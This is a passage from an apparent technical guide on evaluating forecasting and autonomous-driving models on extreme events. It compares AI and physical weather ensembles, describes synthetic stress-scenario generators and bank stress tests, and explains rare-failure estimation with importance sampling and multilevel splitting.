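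Ensemble forecasts supply the probabilities. ECMWF runs its physical model 50 times from slightly different starting conditions, and if five of the 50 runs exceed 35°C, the forecast probability is 10%. AI ensembles produce their members differently. WeatherGen, a version of Google DeepMind's GenCast, generates each member by gradually turning random noise into a weather map. Google trained WeatherNext 2 with the CRPS itself as the loss, so training does not reward forecasting only the mean.

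### Extracting probabilities from single forecasts

In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (June 2026), Biegert, Allen and colleagues retested HRES and the same AI models on the weather of 2020 without rewarding or penalizing them for issuing means. For each place, variable and lead time, they converted every forecast into a probability distribution. They chose the distributions that gave the lowest CRPS, requiring only that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution. They then applied the threshold-weighted score.

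This procedure does not penalize a model for forecasting 36°C before every 40°C day, provided that its 36°C forecasts reliably signal such days. It measures how much information a forecast contains, regardless of bias. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for all four variables tested (temperature, wind, air pressure and rain), and for every type of record and lead time.

This result describes potential skill, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the distributions to the same 2020 data they used to score them. A forecaster would have to fit them to earlier years, and the method gives probability only to values that occurred in those years. If the same years define the record, the forecast gives no probability to breaking it. The procedure therefore can't warn of a new record, even though the underlying forecasts may contain the information needed to do so.

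Biegert and colleagues also describe a follow-up study of the 2022 records, co-authored by Zhang. The researchers started HRES and three AI models from the same data and scored them against the same data. When they selected cases by outcome, HRES scored best. When they measured information with the weighted score, HRES was best only at short lead times. The AI models forecast records less often, so most of their error came from missed records, while most of HRES's error came from false alarms, which a test limited to actual records leaves out.

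### AI ensembles on record heat

Two studies in October 2026 compared ensembles directly. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2 against ECMWF's physical ensemble on temperatures over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. The study also included a corrected version of the physical ensemble, because weather services seldom publish raw output. The correction adjusts the mean and spread at each place using forecasts from 2018 and 2019.

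The table compares the four forecasts on record heat. A record counts as missed if it was hotter than every member of the ensemble. The miss rates cover lead times from 12 hours to five days, and the other columns are for forecasts three days ahead.

| Ensemble | Records missed | Actual records per record forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 39–45% | 1.48 | – |
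| Physical, corrected | 9–16% | 0.72 | 14% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 0.95 | 21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 0.97 | 24% |

Both AI models clearly beat the corrected physical ensemble on the Brier score, which counts false alarms. The ensemble looks as good as the AI models on miss rate alone, but it missed few records partly because it forecast too many. Only 0.72 records occurred for each one it forecast. The miss rate doesn't reflect these false alarms because it counts only the days on which a record was set, a weakness it shares with any other test that selects by outcome.

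During the European heatwave of July 2022, the physical ensemble's forecasts for London settled below the true temperature as the day approached. Twelve hours ahead, all its members were still too cool, while the AI ensembles still assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the one that occurred. In Brussels, the AI models' forecasts were at first too hot but were later corrected.

Wessel and colleagues conclude that much of AI's reported weakness on extremes comes from comparing mean forecasts with a single physical simulation. They don't rule out that AI models have trouble extrapolating, but they found that the AI ensembles were no worse than the physical one at forecasting record heat in 2022.

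### Beyond the old record

*Beyond the record* tests whether the AI advantage lasts as new records exceed old ones by wider margins. It compares four AI ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on the weather of 2022. It measures the margins in local standard deviations, based on how much the month's highest value varies from year to year.

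For heat two days ahead, the AI ensembles' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than the physical ensemble's at the old record and 55–62% better at two standard deviations beyond it. For wind two days ahead, three of the AI ensembles still scored 16–19% better at the old record, but GenCast-mini scored 29% worse. At ten days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the wind record, two of those three, including WeatherNext 2, scored about 5% worse than the physical ensemble.

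Only 28 cases in the whole year exceeded the old heat record by two standard deviations, and neighboring cases may belong to the same heatwave. The physical ensemble forecast such extreme heat about eight times as often as it occurred, so the AI models' 55–62% improvement came mainly from fewer false alarms. It is not evidence that they better forecast the extreme heat that did occur. On the 28 actual cases, WeatherNext 2's ordinary CRPS was 18% worse than the physical ensemble's, though selecting cases by outcome favors the ensemble because it forecast too much extreme heat.

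For cold, the AI models scored better than the physical ensemble on the events that actually occurred. Two days ahead and two standard deviations beyond the record, WeatherNext 2's mean threshold-weighted score on those events was 0.38, against 0.74 for the ensemble (lower is better).

The two October studies seem to disagree about the physical ensemble. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast heat records too rarely, while the other team found that it forecast the most extreme ones far too often. The studies used different thresholds, grids and ground-truth data.

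### Which data count as the truth

Thermometers don't cover every grid square, so researchers score forecasts against a reconstruction of the weather, such as ERA5 or the HRES analysis. The HRES analysis is the starting state that ECMWF estimates from observations each time it runs HRES. The two reconstructions often differ on extremes. In 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat records in ERA5 and 795,818 in the HRES analysis, but only 317,268 appeared in both.

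*Beyond the record* repeats part of Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a coarser grid. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) errors of forecasts made two days ahead for records set in ERA5 in 2020. The forecasts and cases are the same throughout, and only the data used to measure the error change.

| Model | Heat, against ERA5 (°C) | Heat, against HRES analysis (°C) | Wind, against ERA5 (m/s) | Wind, against HRES analysis (m/s) |
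|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.35 | 1.16 |
| GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.59 | 1.51 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.48 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.53 |
| FuXi | 1.42 | 1.49 | 1.50 | 1.43 |

For heat, HRES ranks last when scored against ERA5 and first when scored against its own analysis. In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES against its own analysis and the AI models against ERA5. This common practice is meant to avoid penalizing a model for differences between the two data sets. In the table, it means comparing 0.87 for HRES with about 1.4 for the AI models, which favors HRES.

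Even when researchers select cases by forecast, the choice of reference data can change which model scores better. In the 1,716 cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a heat record, GraphCast had the smaller error when measured against ERA5, but HRES had the smaller error when measured against its own analysis. HRES's lead on wind records is more robust, since it appears with both data sets when the researchers select cases by outcome.

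In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored HRES and versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather intended for daily use against the same data, the HRES analysis. HRES was still more accurate on record-breaking events. The version of GraphCast had received extra training on that analysis, so unfamiliar data are a less likely explanation for its larger errors. But the AI models still issued single forecasts, and the comparison still selected events by their outcome.

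The choice of reference data also affects results for ensembles. In the study by Wessel and colleagues, both AI ensembles clearly beat the physical ensemble when scored against the HRES analysis. Against ERA5, the physical ensemble had the better Brier score for heat records three days ahead. By contrast, a GenCast model trained only on ERA5 had its best results in 2020 against ERA5.

Wessel and colleagues therefore tested the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. None of the AI models had trained on these directly, although both reconstructions draw on them. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 10% better than the physical ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 7% better. This is the strongest evidence for the AI ensembles, but the margins are much smaller than the 24% and 21% against the HRES analysis. The miss rates were also far higher, with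 about half of the station records hotter than every AI member and 62–63% hotter than every member of the physical ensemble. A forecast for a whole grid square often falls short of the peak at one thermometer, so the station results are more relevant to anyone who needs a warning for a particular town.

### Cyclones and extreme rain

Both ensemble studies cover one year, and neither tests cyclones or rain. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested cyclones from 2025. For about 90% of the 41 storms that could be scored, WeatherNext 2 (called FGN in the paper) gave more probability to the storm's true position than the physical ensemble did. But for roughly the first several days, it forecast peak winds that were too weak, while the physical ensemble stayed within 10% of the HRES analysis.

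These results also depend on the choice of storms. Chalumeau and colleagues chose storms already known to have reached hurricane strength, so their test can't count cyclones that a model forecast but that never formed. They acknowledge this and call for tests that include periods without cyclones. A good score on the storms of 2025 also doesn't show how a model would handle a storm stronger than any in its training data. The cyclone-removal experiment tested that more directly.

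ERA5, the usual reference data, contains too much drizzle and too little heavy rain, so a model can agree with it closely and still underestimate floods. Zhang and colleagues left rain out for this reason. In *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*, Schmitt, Delorme and colleagues (2026) retrained ECMWF's AI model on satellite rainfall estimates to produce a new version, Laxmi. They then compared how often each model produced heavy rain with how often the satellites recorded it.

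Laxmi produced 38% as many daily totals above 100 mm as the satellites recorded, and the physical model produced 17% as many. Above 300 mm, Laxmi produced none, while the physical model produced about 10% of the recorded number. An average over all heavy rain would have hidden that reversal. These figures compare frequencies, so they don't show whether the rain fell in the right place. They also favor Laxmi somewhat, because the satellite data used as the truth were also its training target.

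A model can forecast the location of heavy rain well but still get the amount wrong. *Global Evaluation of AI and NWP Precipitation Forecasts During Atmospheric River Events* (2026) examines forecasts for atmospheric rivers, the long bands of moist air that bring much of the heavy rain to some coasts. AI models predicted the rain's location better than physical models did, but they underpredicted the largest totals at longer lead times. For both cyclones and extreme rain, the current evidence supports using AI to forecast where an event will strike, with more caution about how severe it will be.

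### A checklist for any tail evaluation

The same precautions apply to models of demand, fraud or equipment failure. Someone who runs a tail evaluation, or reads one, can check the following:

1. Set the threshold for an extreme case before looking at the outcomes, using past data.
2. Score every case, including the uneventful ones. A shop that reviews only the days when it ran out of strawberries will never count the strawberries it threw away.
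3. Compare forecasts of the same kind, preferably probabilities. If a model gives only one number, find out whether it is a mean, a median or one possible scenario.
4. Use a proper score that gives extra weight to the tail, and report the ordinary score beside it. The tail score ignores everything that happens below the threshold.
5. Report misses, false alarms and the ratio of forecast to actual events separately. A better total score can come entirely from fewer false alarms.
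6. Repeat the test with a second source of truth, ideally direct measurements that none of the models trained on. If the ranking changes, report both results.
7. Count separate events, not rows of data. Thousands of records from three heatwaves are closer to three observations than to thousands, and estimating how often a rare failure happens takes other methods.
8. Check what the model saw in training. A good score on local records may depend on similar events elsewhere in the data.

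## Building synthetic extreme scenarios for stress tests

Past data contain few extreme events, so even a fair test on them covers few situations. A stress test adds scenarios that engineers construct, including gray swans. Failing a realistic scenario proves that the model has a weakness, but passing shows only that it can handle the scenarios the engineers ran. Engineers can create scenarios by replaying and worsening past events, simulating new events from physical laws, asking experts to write scenarios, or training a generative model.

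### Replaying and worsening past events

The simplest stress test replays a recorded event. This works for a weather or sales forecast, which doesn't affect the events in the recording. It works less well for a self-driving car, because in a plain replay the other vehicles follow their recorded paths whatever the tested car does. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the vehicle behind may drive through it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls such replays insufficient and recommends closed-loop simulation, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to the tested car. A trading model has the same problem if its sales would have pushed prices down further.

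Engineers can also make a real event worse, for example by speeding up an oncoming car or strengthening a hurricane, as Hakim and Agrawal do. Most details still come from the real event, which makes the scenario easier to defend as realistic. But changing one detail can make it inconsistent with the others. If an engineer triples the rain in a recorded storm without changing the moisture that fed it, the resulting weather couldn't occur.

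### Simulating with physical laws

A physical simulator avoids this inconsistency because it calculates all the variables together. To create an extreme storm, researchers change the starting state of the atmosphere, run the equations forward many times and keep the worst results. The basic physical laws still hold in conditions that nobody has recorded, so the simulator can produce events that are absent from the data.

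Simulators approximate processes that are too small to compute directly, such as those inside storm clouds, and the approximations can fail in extreme conditions. For example, the physical model in Schmitt and colleagues' rainfall comparison produced far too few very wet days, so a flood-warning system tested on its output would face too few of the cases that matter most. Shopping and financial markets have no equations as reliable as those of physics, so experts often write the scenarios themselves.

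### Writing scenarios: bank stress tests

Each year, the US Federal Reserve tests whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Its way of writing scenarios would also work for testing machine-learning models.

The Federal Reserve's *2026 Stress Test Scenarios* begins with investors suddenly becoming less willing to take risks. Stock prices fall about 58% in three quarters. Households and businesses cut their spending, unemployment rises from 4.5% to 10%, and house prices fall 30%. The full scenario gives values for 28 variables over 13 quarters. The Fed uses guides to set ranges for many of them, and an economic model to calculate output, income and inflation to match the rise in unemployment. Banks with large trading operations also face a sudden market shock and the default of their largest trading partner. The Fed generally makes its scenario harsher when the economy is strong,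 and says the scenario is not a forecast.

In the June results, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that the 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined ratio of top-quality capital to risk-weighted assets would fall from 12.8% to 11.2%, still well above the 4.5% minimum. The decline was smaller than in recent years, even though several shocks were larger than in 2025.

| Change in the scenario | 2025 | 2026 |
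|---|---|---|
| Stock prices | −50% | −58% |
| Commercial real estate prices | −30% | −39% |
| House prices | −33% | −30% |
| Economic output | −7.8% | −4.6% |
| Ten-year government bond yield | −3.3 points | −1.8 points |

Commercial real estate prices fell more than in the 2025 scenario, which contributed to higher loan losses. But interest rates fell less, which raised the banks' projected interest income, and the banks had also entered the test with stronger revenue. The damage depends on what each bank owns and owes, so no single number can rank the two scenarios by severity. Rates fall in both recessions, so neither would reveal much about a bank whose main weakness is a sharp rise in rates.

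### Why ordinary generators produce too few extremes

A generative model learns from real examples to produce new ones that resemble them. It can supply thousands of scenarios without a story or a set of equations. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into synthetic examples. Another, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Both improve during training until the discriminator can hardly tell synthetic examples from real ones.

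Rare extremes have as little influence on an ordinary generator's training as on a forecasting model's. The generator's design is also a problem because its random inputs usually come from a bell curve, and most generators can stretch the distance between two inputs only by a limited factor.

Suppose a generator multiplies a standard normal input by 10. A value above 30 requires an input more than three standard deviations above the mean. A value above 60 requires more than six, which is over a million times rarer. A bigger multiplier would move these thresholds, but the tail would stay thin.

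*Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (Gamage, Gu and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard generators of this kind "necessarily output a light-tailed distribution". One remedy is to draw the random inputs from a heavy-tailed distribution instead of a bell curve, as in HTGAN, which Gu and colleagues describe in their survey.

### ExGAN: training on ever more extreme data

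Bhatia, Jain and Hooi (2020), in *ExGAN*, tackled the shortage of extreme examples by shifting the training data toward the tail in stages. The user chooses a measure of extremeness and a probability $\tau$. In their experiment, each example was a map of one day's rainfall across the United States, and the measure was the map's total rainfall. Setting $\tau = 0.001$ asks for a total that only one day in 1,000 exceeds. The method then works as follows:

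1. Train an ordinary GAN on all the maps.
2. Keep the wettest 75% of the real maps. Generate new maps, keep the wettest 75% of those, and use them to bring the data set back to its original size.
3. Retrain the GAN on this wetter data set and repeat. After ten rounds, only the wettest $0.75^{10}$, or 5.6%, of the real maps remain.
4. Divide $\tau$ by 0.056 to adjust for the shift. A 1-in-1,000 day in the original data is about a 1-in-56 day in the new set.
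5. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the rainfall totals in the new set, and use it to find the total that has this adjusted probability.
6. Train another GAN that takes a desired total as an input, with a penalty for missing it, and request maps with the total from step 5.

After training on data from 2010 to 2016, ExGAN produced maps whose totals differed from the requested ones by 3.1% on average. It reproduced very wet days from 2017 to 2020 more closely than an ordinary GAN did (reconstruction error 0.0172 versus 0.0292). ExGAN generated 100 maps at the 1-in-1,000 level in 0.002 seconds, while repeated sampling from the ordinary GAN produced none in an hour.

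None of this shows that a "1-in-1,000" map really has that probability. The 3.1% measures how closely the generator matches the requested total, not whether that total is right. The test days were those wetter than 95% of the training days, which is far less extreme than 1 in 1,000. The evidence that the 1-in-10,000 maps are realistic is that they look right. Seven years contain about 2,550 days, so the final training set would have had about 140 real maps and 2,400 generated ones. Errors made in one round could carry over to the next. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no theoretical guarantee.

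The choice of measure matters too. A storm that devastates one city may barely change the national total, so engineers testing a city's drains would need a local measure.

### CVaR-GPA: correcting an existing generator

Gamage and colleagues' method, CVaR-GPA, adjusts samples from an existing generator without changing the generator. In their river data, one sample is the flow at 64 gauges on a single day, which they treat as a point in 64-dimensional space. Points farther from zero represent more extreme days.

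Let $P$ be the distribution of the real samples and $Q$ that of the generated ones. The method moves the generated samples to reduce

$$D(Q,P)+\lambda\bigl(C(P)-C(Q)\bigr)^2$$

where $D$ measures the overall difference between the distributions and $C$ is the CVaR of the distance from zero, the mean distance of the most extreme samples. The number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the tail. Each round has three steps:

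1. Train a neural network to tell the generated samples from the real ones. Its gradient shows which way to move each generated sample to make it more realistic.
2. Calculate $C(P)$ and $C(Q)$. If the generated extremes are too mild, add a push that moves them outward, and if they are too severe, pull them inward. The strength of the push is proportional to the gap.
3. Move all the samples a small distance, and start again unless they have almost stopped moving.

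The extra push is needed because the training data contain very few real extremes. Without it, the samples often stop moving before their distribution has the right tail.

The researchers applied the method to seven generators and four data sets, and it reduced the error in 55 of 56 comparisons. On average, tail error fell 5.4-fold for 20 years of river flows in the Ohio River basin and 16.1-fold for the returns of 25 stock portfolios.

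These are large improvements, but they show only that the method can bring a generator closer to the extremes on record. The river experiment used all 7,305 days as its target, leaving none for a separate test. With the researchers' settings, $C$ depends mainly on the three most extreme days, which could all belong to the same flood. *Diachronic Sample Integration* (2026), a paper on estimating tail risk from generative models, warns that such tail averages are hard to estimate reliably from limited data. Gamage and colleagues prove that the error in estimating $C(P)$ doesn't grow with the number of gauges, but their bound gets weaker as the tail fraction shrinks, so it is weak for a tail of only three days. The loss is lowest when the generated samples match the recorded data exactly, so the method provides no independent evidence about floods larger than any on record.

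### Waymo's driving simulator

A synthetic driving scenario has to include what the car's sensors would detect. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) describes how the company adapted Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D environments, to do this. Genie 3 learned from a very large and varied collection of videos, so it can depict situations that Waymo's cars have never encountered. Waymo trained it further to generate matching camera images and lidar data, which are distance measurements made with lasers. The company's examples include a tornado, a truck blocking the road while facing the wrong way, an elephant, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture.

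Engineers can change how the tested car drives, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can rearrange the road, traffic signals and other road users, or set the weather and time of day by describing them in words. They can also convert ordinary dashcam footage into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have detected.

Waymo calls the results "hyper-realistic". It reports that they hold up better than 3D reconstructions of recorded drives, which break down when the simulated car strays too far from the original route. The company considers simulations made from real footage the most realistic. But its announcement gives no measurements for these claims, such as the error in the simulated lidar or how often the car makes the same decision in a real drive and a simulated copy.

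Long simulations are also harder to keep stable. According to the abstract of *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Genie 3 stays consistent for minutes at a time. Waymo has a more efficient version for longer scenes. A few minutes are enough to simulate a near-collision, but the strain on a fleet during a blackout like San Francisco's can build up over hours and would need a different kind of simulation.

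### Choosing which scenarios to run

A scenario can be so severe that no model could pass it, or so mild that every model does. One way to balance severity and plausibility is to limit how unusual a scenario may be and look for the most damaging one within that limit. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how variables normally move together. For two variables that are $x$ and $y$ standard deviations from normal and have a correlation of $\rho$, it is

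$$d=\sqrt{\frac{x^2-2\rho xy+y^2}{1-\rho^2}}$$

Suppose temperature and electricity demand have a correlation of 0.8. If both are three standard deviations above normal, the scenario's Mahalanobis distance from normal conditions is 3.2. If temperature is three above and demand three below, the distance is 9.5. A limit of 4 would allow the first scenario and exclude the second. But the correlation comes mostly from ordinary days. If a heatwave causes a blackout, demand collapses while the temperature stays high, so the limit would exclude an event that an electricity company needs to test. Experts should therefore be able to add scenarios that the limit excludes.

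Tests that change one condition at a time make failures easier to explain, but they miss dangerous combinations, such as the wind and humidity behind the Dubai storm. Testing every combination soon becomes impossible. Ten conditions with five settings each give almost 10 million scenarios.

Engineers can instead search for failures by repeatedly running a scenario and changing it to increase the model's loss. *Generative Adversarial Regression (GAR)* (2026) applies a similar idea to training a generator of financial scenarios, searching for worst-case decision policies during training instead of using a fixed set of benchmarks.

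A search for failures usually finds more of them than a fixed set of scenarios does with the same amount of computation. Fixed scenarios are better for comparing two models, since both are tested on the same cases. The failure rate in a search does not measure how often the model would fail in use, because the search concentrates on bad cases.

### How simulated tests mislead

A generator usually has the same gaps as its training data. A rainfall generator trained on data from 2010 to 2016 has no examples of a type of storm that never occurred in those years. Training on broader data helps, as with Genie 3's videos, but makes the output harder to check. A video of a tornado shows what a camera would see but doesn't show what Waymo's lidar would measure.

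Engineers who also train or tune a model in the simulator may reward behavior that works only there. If simulated drivers always brake when another car merges, a car that forces its way into traffic will never crash in the simulation, but some real drivers won't brake in time. Searches can also turn up glitches in the simulator that look like failures of the model. Even a realistic-looking number can come from a glitch, like the Category 5 pressures in the unstable cyclone forecasts.

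The scoring can be wrong as well. Waymo uses a separate AI model, the Critic, to look for bad driving in simulation and on the road, so that the driving model isn't left to evaluate itself. This guards against lenient scoring, but a critic can't correct for unrealistic simulated traffic behavior.

Developers may also prepare for the specific scenarios they know will be tested. The Fed took comments on its proposed 2026 scenarios until December 1, 2025, and then tested the banks' balance sheets as of December 31. Banks therefore had at least a month to reduce the holdings that would lose most. This doesn't show that any bank did so, and the Fed later decided to leave capital requirements unchanged until 2027, which removed much of the benefit. But the opportunity will recur, because on September 30, 2026, the Fed voted 6–1 for changes that include seeking comments on its scenarios and models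 every year, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

Publishing the scenarios lets outsiders find mistakes in them. A developer can keep much of that benefit by publishing the method and some examples while holding back other scenarios for the final test. Once engineers have used a held-back scenario to fix the model, they need a new one for that test.

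### Checking the simulator and the coverage

The most direct way to check a simulator is to compare its output with real extreme events that its developers kept out of its training. For a driving simulator, engineers can run the driving software on a recorded drive and on a simulated copy of that drive. The software should detect the same objects and make the same decisions in both. Simulated images that look realistic can still fail this test, because a neural network may react to small differences that people don't notice.

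When simulating rain or prices, engineers should compare how often real and simulated values exceed high thresholds, and how often several variables are extreme together. Simulated events should also obey known physical limits. When a model fails in a scenario, engineers can repeat it in another simulator or, for a car, on a test track. If the failure appears in only one simulator, that simulator may have caused it.

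These checks work only where real data exist, so engineers have to assume that the simulator remains accurate beyond the worst event on record. They can make a scenario more severe in small steps and note where the real data end, so that readers know which results depend on that assumption.

Even accurate simulation can't reveal failures in scenarios that nobody runs. In February 2026, Waymo published its simulation of the flooded cul-de-sac. On April 20, one of its empty cars slowed down but still entered a flooded section of a Texas road with a 40 mph speed limit (ABC7 News, *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road*, 2026). The recall notice from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), covers 3,791 driving systems that might drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. As an interim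 measure, Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps.

The recall doesn't prove that the simulator was inaccurate, because Waymo may not have tested that combination of water and road speed, or may have misjudged the result. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 robotaxis that might enter closed construction zones, according to *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (具身研习社, 2026), a Chinese trade column on why driving simulators struggle with roadworks. The column argues that scenes covered in training can still lead to new failures when they combine with different speeds, traffic and temporary signs. A report that a car "passed the flood test" is therefore too vague to judge unless it gives the water depths, road speeds, visibility and traffic that the engineers tested, and the combinations they left out.

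## Estimating how often rare failures happen

A stress test may show that a self-driving car drives into floodwater, but not whether that will happen once a week or once a century. Engineers need the failure rate to decide whether the risk is acceptable. They can count failures in ordinary trials, simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and adjust the estimate to match their real frequency, or use the frequency of near-failures to estimate the frequency of failures.

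### Counting failures

Suppose a model completes $n$ independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for a small $p$ gives about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The failure rate is therefore below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. A thousand trials without a failure show only that the rate is below 0.3%, and showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. If one failure occurs, it takes about 4.7 million trials in total.

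Many safe models would not pass this test. A model with a failure rate of exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million trials without a failure. For a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about one in 58 million.

The rule also holds only if the trials resemble real use and the model stays the same. Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver. If a certain kind of crash had never happened in those miles, the rule would put its rate below one in 67 million miles. But Waymo has changed its software and expanded to new cities along the way, so the early miles are weaker evidence about today's cars. Similarly, engineers who fix a failure can't remove it from the record and still count the earlier clean trials, because the fix may have introduced a new fault.

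Measuring a rate takes more trials than bounding it. In $N$ runs of plain simulation, the relative standard error of the estimated rate is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

or roughly one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. For a 1-in-100,000 failure, that means about 10 million runs, a figure that *SCARCE* (2026), a paper on rare failures of AI systems, also gives. At one minute per run, a single computer would need 19 years.

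Even billions of samples can be too few to measure a very small probability precisely. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses reference probabilities that other researchers obtained from 4.3 billion runs of a small language model. An output with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in those runs, so its measured probability has a relative standard error of about 48%.

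### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by simulating rare cases more often than they occur, then weighting the results back to their true frequency. Let $P(x)$ be the probability of scenario $x$ in real use and $Q(x)$ its probability in the simulation. The estimated failure rate from $N$ simulated scenarios is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{\text{the model fails on }x_i\}$$

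where the last factor is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. If the simulation makes a scenario 1,000 times as common as it really is, each failure in it counts for one-thousandth.

Suppose a self-driving car meets black ice on one drive in 10,000, crashes on 10% of icy drives and never crashes otherwise. Its true crash rate is 1 in 100,000, so plain simulation needs about 10 million runs to estimate the rate with an error of about 10%. If engineers instead put ice in half the simulated drives, they can correct for the extra ice by giving each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 2,000 runs they would see about 1,000 icy drives and 100 crashes, for an estimate of 100 × 0.0002/2,000 = 0.00001. This matches the true rate, and the error is again about 10%.

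Now suppose the car also crashes on one ice-free drive in 20,000, when low sun blinds a camera, and the engineers haven't anticipated this. The true crash rate is then 6 in 100,000. Only about 1,000 of the 2,000 runs are without ice, so there is a 95% chance that they include no sun crash and the estimate stays near 1 in 100,000, a sixth of the true rate. Otherwise, they usually include one sun crash, which gets a weight of about 2 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, or 17 times too high. The estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but nearly every individual estimate is badly wrong. The usual error bar doesn't reveal this, because the engineers compute it from the same runs, which most of the time include no sun crash.

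*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. If $Q$ gives a type of failure no probability, the estimate is too low even on average. Repeating the estimate with a very different $Q$ helps, since the two samplers are less likely to miss the same failures.

A perfect $Q$ would draw only failures, in proportion to how often they occur. Every weight would then equal the true failure rate, so a single run would give the exact answer. Constructing this $Q$ requires already knowing the failure rate, so practical methods try to approximate $Q$ instead.

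### Crash rates in simulated traffic

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used importance sampling to test a complete self-driving system, from sensors to steering. The team included Duchi and Namkoong, who published their method for worst-fraction training the same year.

The researchers tested a simulated car among five others on a two-kilometer stretch of Interstate 80 in California. To build $P$, the model of ordinary traffic, they trained several neural networks to imitate human drivers in recordings of that highway, and used the differences among the networks to represent a range of driving styles. Each scenario consisted of the vehicles' starting positions, directions and speeds, plus 404 numbers that determined how the other drivers behaved. They measured danger by the shortest time to collision at any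 point in the run, calculated from the tested car's center.

To find a good $Q$, they used the cross-entropy method, which works as follows:

1. Draw scenarios from the current $Q$, which at first is the traffic model itself, and simulate them.
2. Select the most dangerous ones, for example the worst 1%.
3. Weight these by how likely they are under the traffic model compared with the current $Q$, and move $Q$ toward them.
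4. Repeat until the search has produced a $Q$ that often generates events as dangerous as the ones of interest.
5. Draw new scenarios from that $Q$ and calculate the weighted failure rate.

The search learned to box in the tested car and to raise the speed of the vehicles behind it by 20%. The resulting simulations contained 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation. The table gives the number of dangerous events per million drives, with standard errors, for a controller that relied mainly on lidar.

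| Time to collision below | Plain, 1.3 million runs | Plain, 100,000 runs | Importance sampling, 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 seconds | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 20 ± 14.1 | 19.8 ± 8.9 |
| 0.19 seconds | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,080 ± 95 |

For the rarer event, importance sampling cut the relative error from about 71% to 45%. That gain is modest, and the comparison leaves out the search, which took 100 rounds of 5,000 simulations, five times as many simulations as the final estimate. For a second, camera-based controller, the search took only 20 rounds of 1,000 simulations, and the resulting $Q$ produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain simulation.

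For the less rare event, the importance-sampling estimate is about 2.5 standard errors below the estimate from the large plain run. This gap could be chance, but we would also expect it if $Q$ rarely generated some of the dangerous scenarios. Engineers can check any rare-event method this way by testing it on milder failures that they can also count directly.

The estimated rate depends on the traffic model. The recordings show how people drive among other people, not how they react to a self-driving car. They also come from one highway, and the researchers chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds. O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is meaningful only to the extent that someone can estimate the distribution of road conditions and driver behavior. In the ice example, if ice really occurs on one drive in 1,000, the estimate is ten times too low, and running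 more simulations won't correct it.

Engineers can at least measure this sensitivity without running new simulations, by recalculating the weights of the existing runs under a different $P$, as long as $Q$ covers the relevant scenarios. If two plausible traffic models give crash rates that differ tenfold, the error bar from the simulation describes only a small part of the uncertainty. The search is still useful when the traffic model is wrong, because a dangerous scenario can reveal a fault in the car even if nobody knows how often that scenario occurs.

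### Reaching a failure in stages

Importance sampling becomes unstable when a scenario has hundreds of variables. The weight of a scenario is a product of many ratios, so a few scenarios can end up with almost all the weight. For this reason, O'Kelly and colleagues had to limit how far their search could move from the traffic model.

Another approach, called multilevel splitting or subset simulation, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. Engineers simulate ordinary scenarios and keep the most dangerous tenth. They copy these, change the copies at random in a way that preserves the correct probabilities, and keep the most dangerous tenth again. After five rounds, they have reached events with a probability of $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000, although no single step required them to observe anything rarer than 1 in 10. In general,

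$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr(\text{level } k \mid \text{level } k-1)$$

where each level is more dangerous than the last and level $K$ is the failure.

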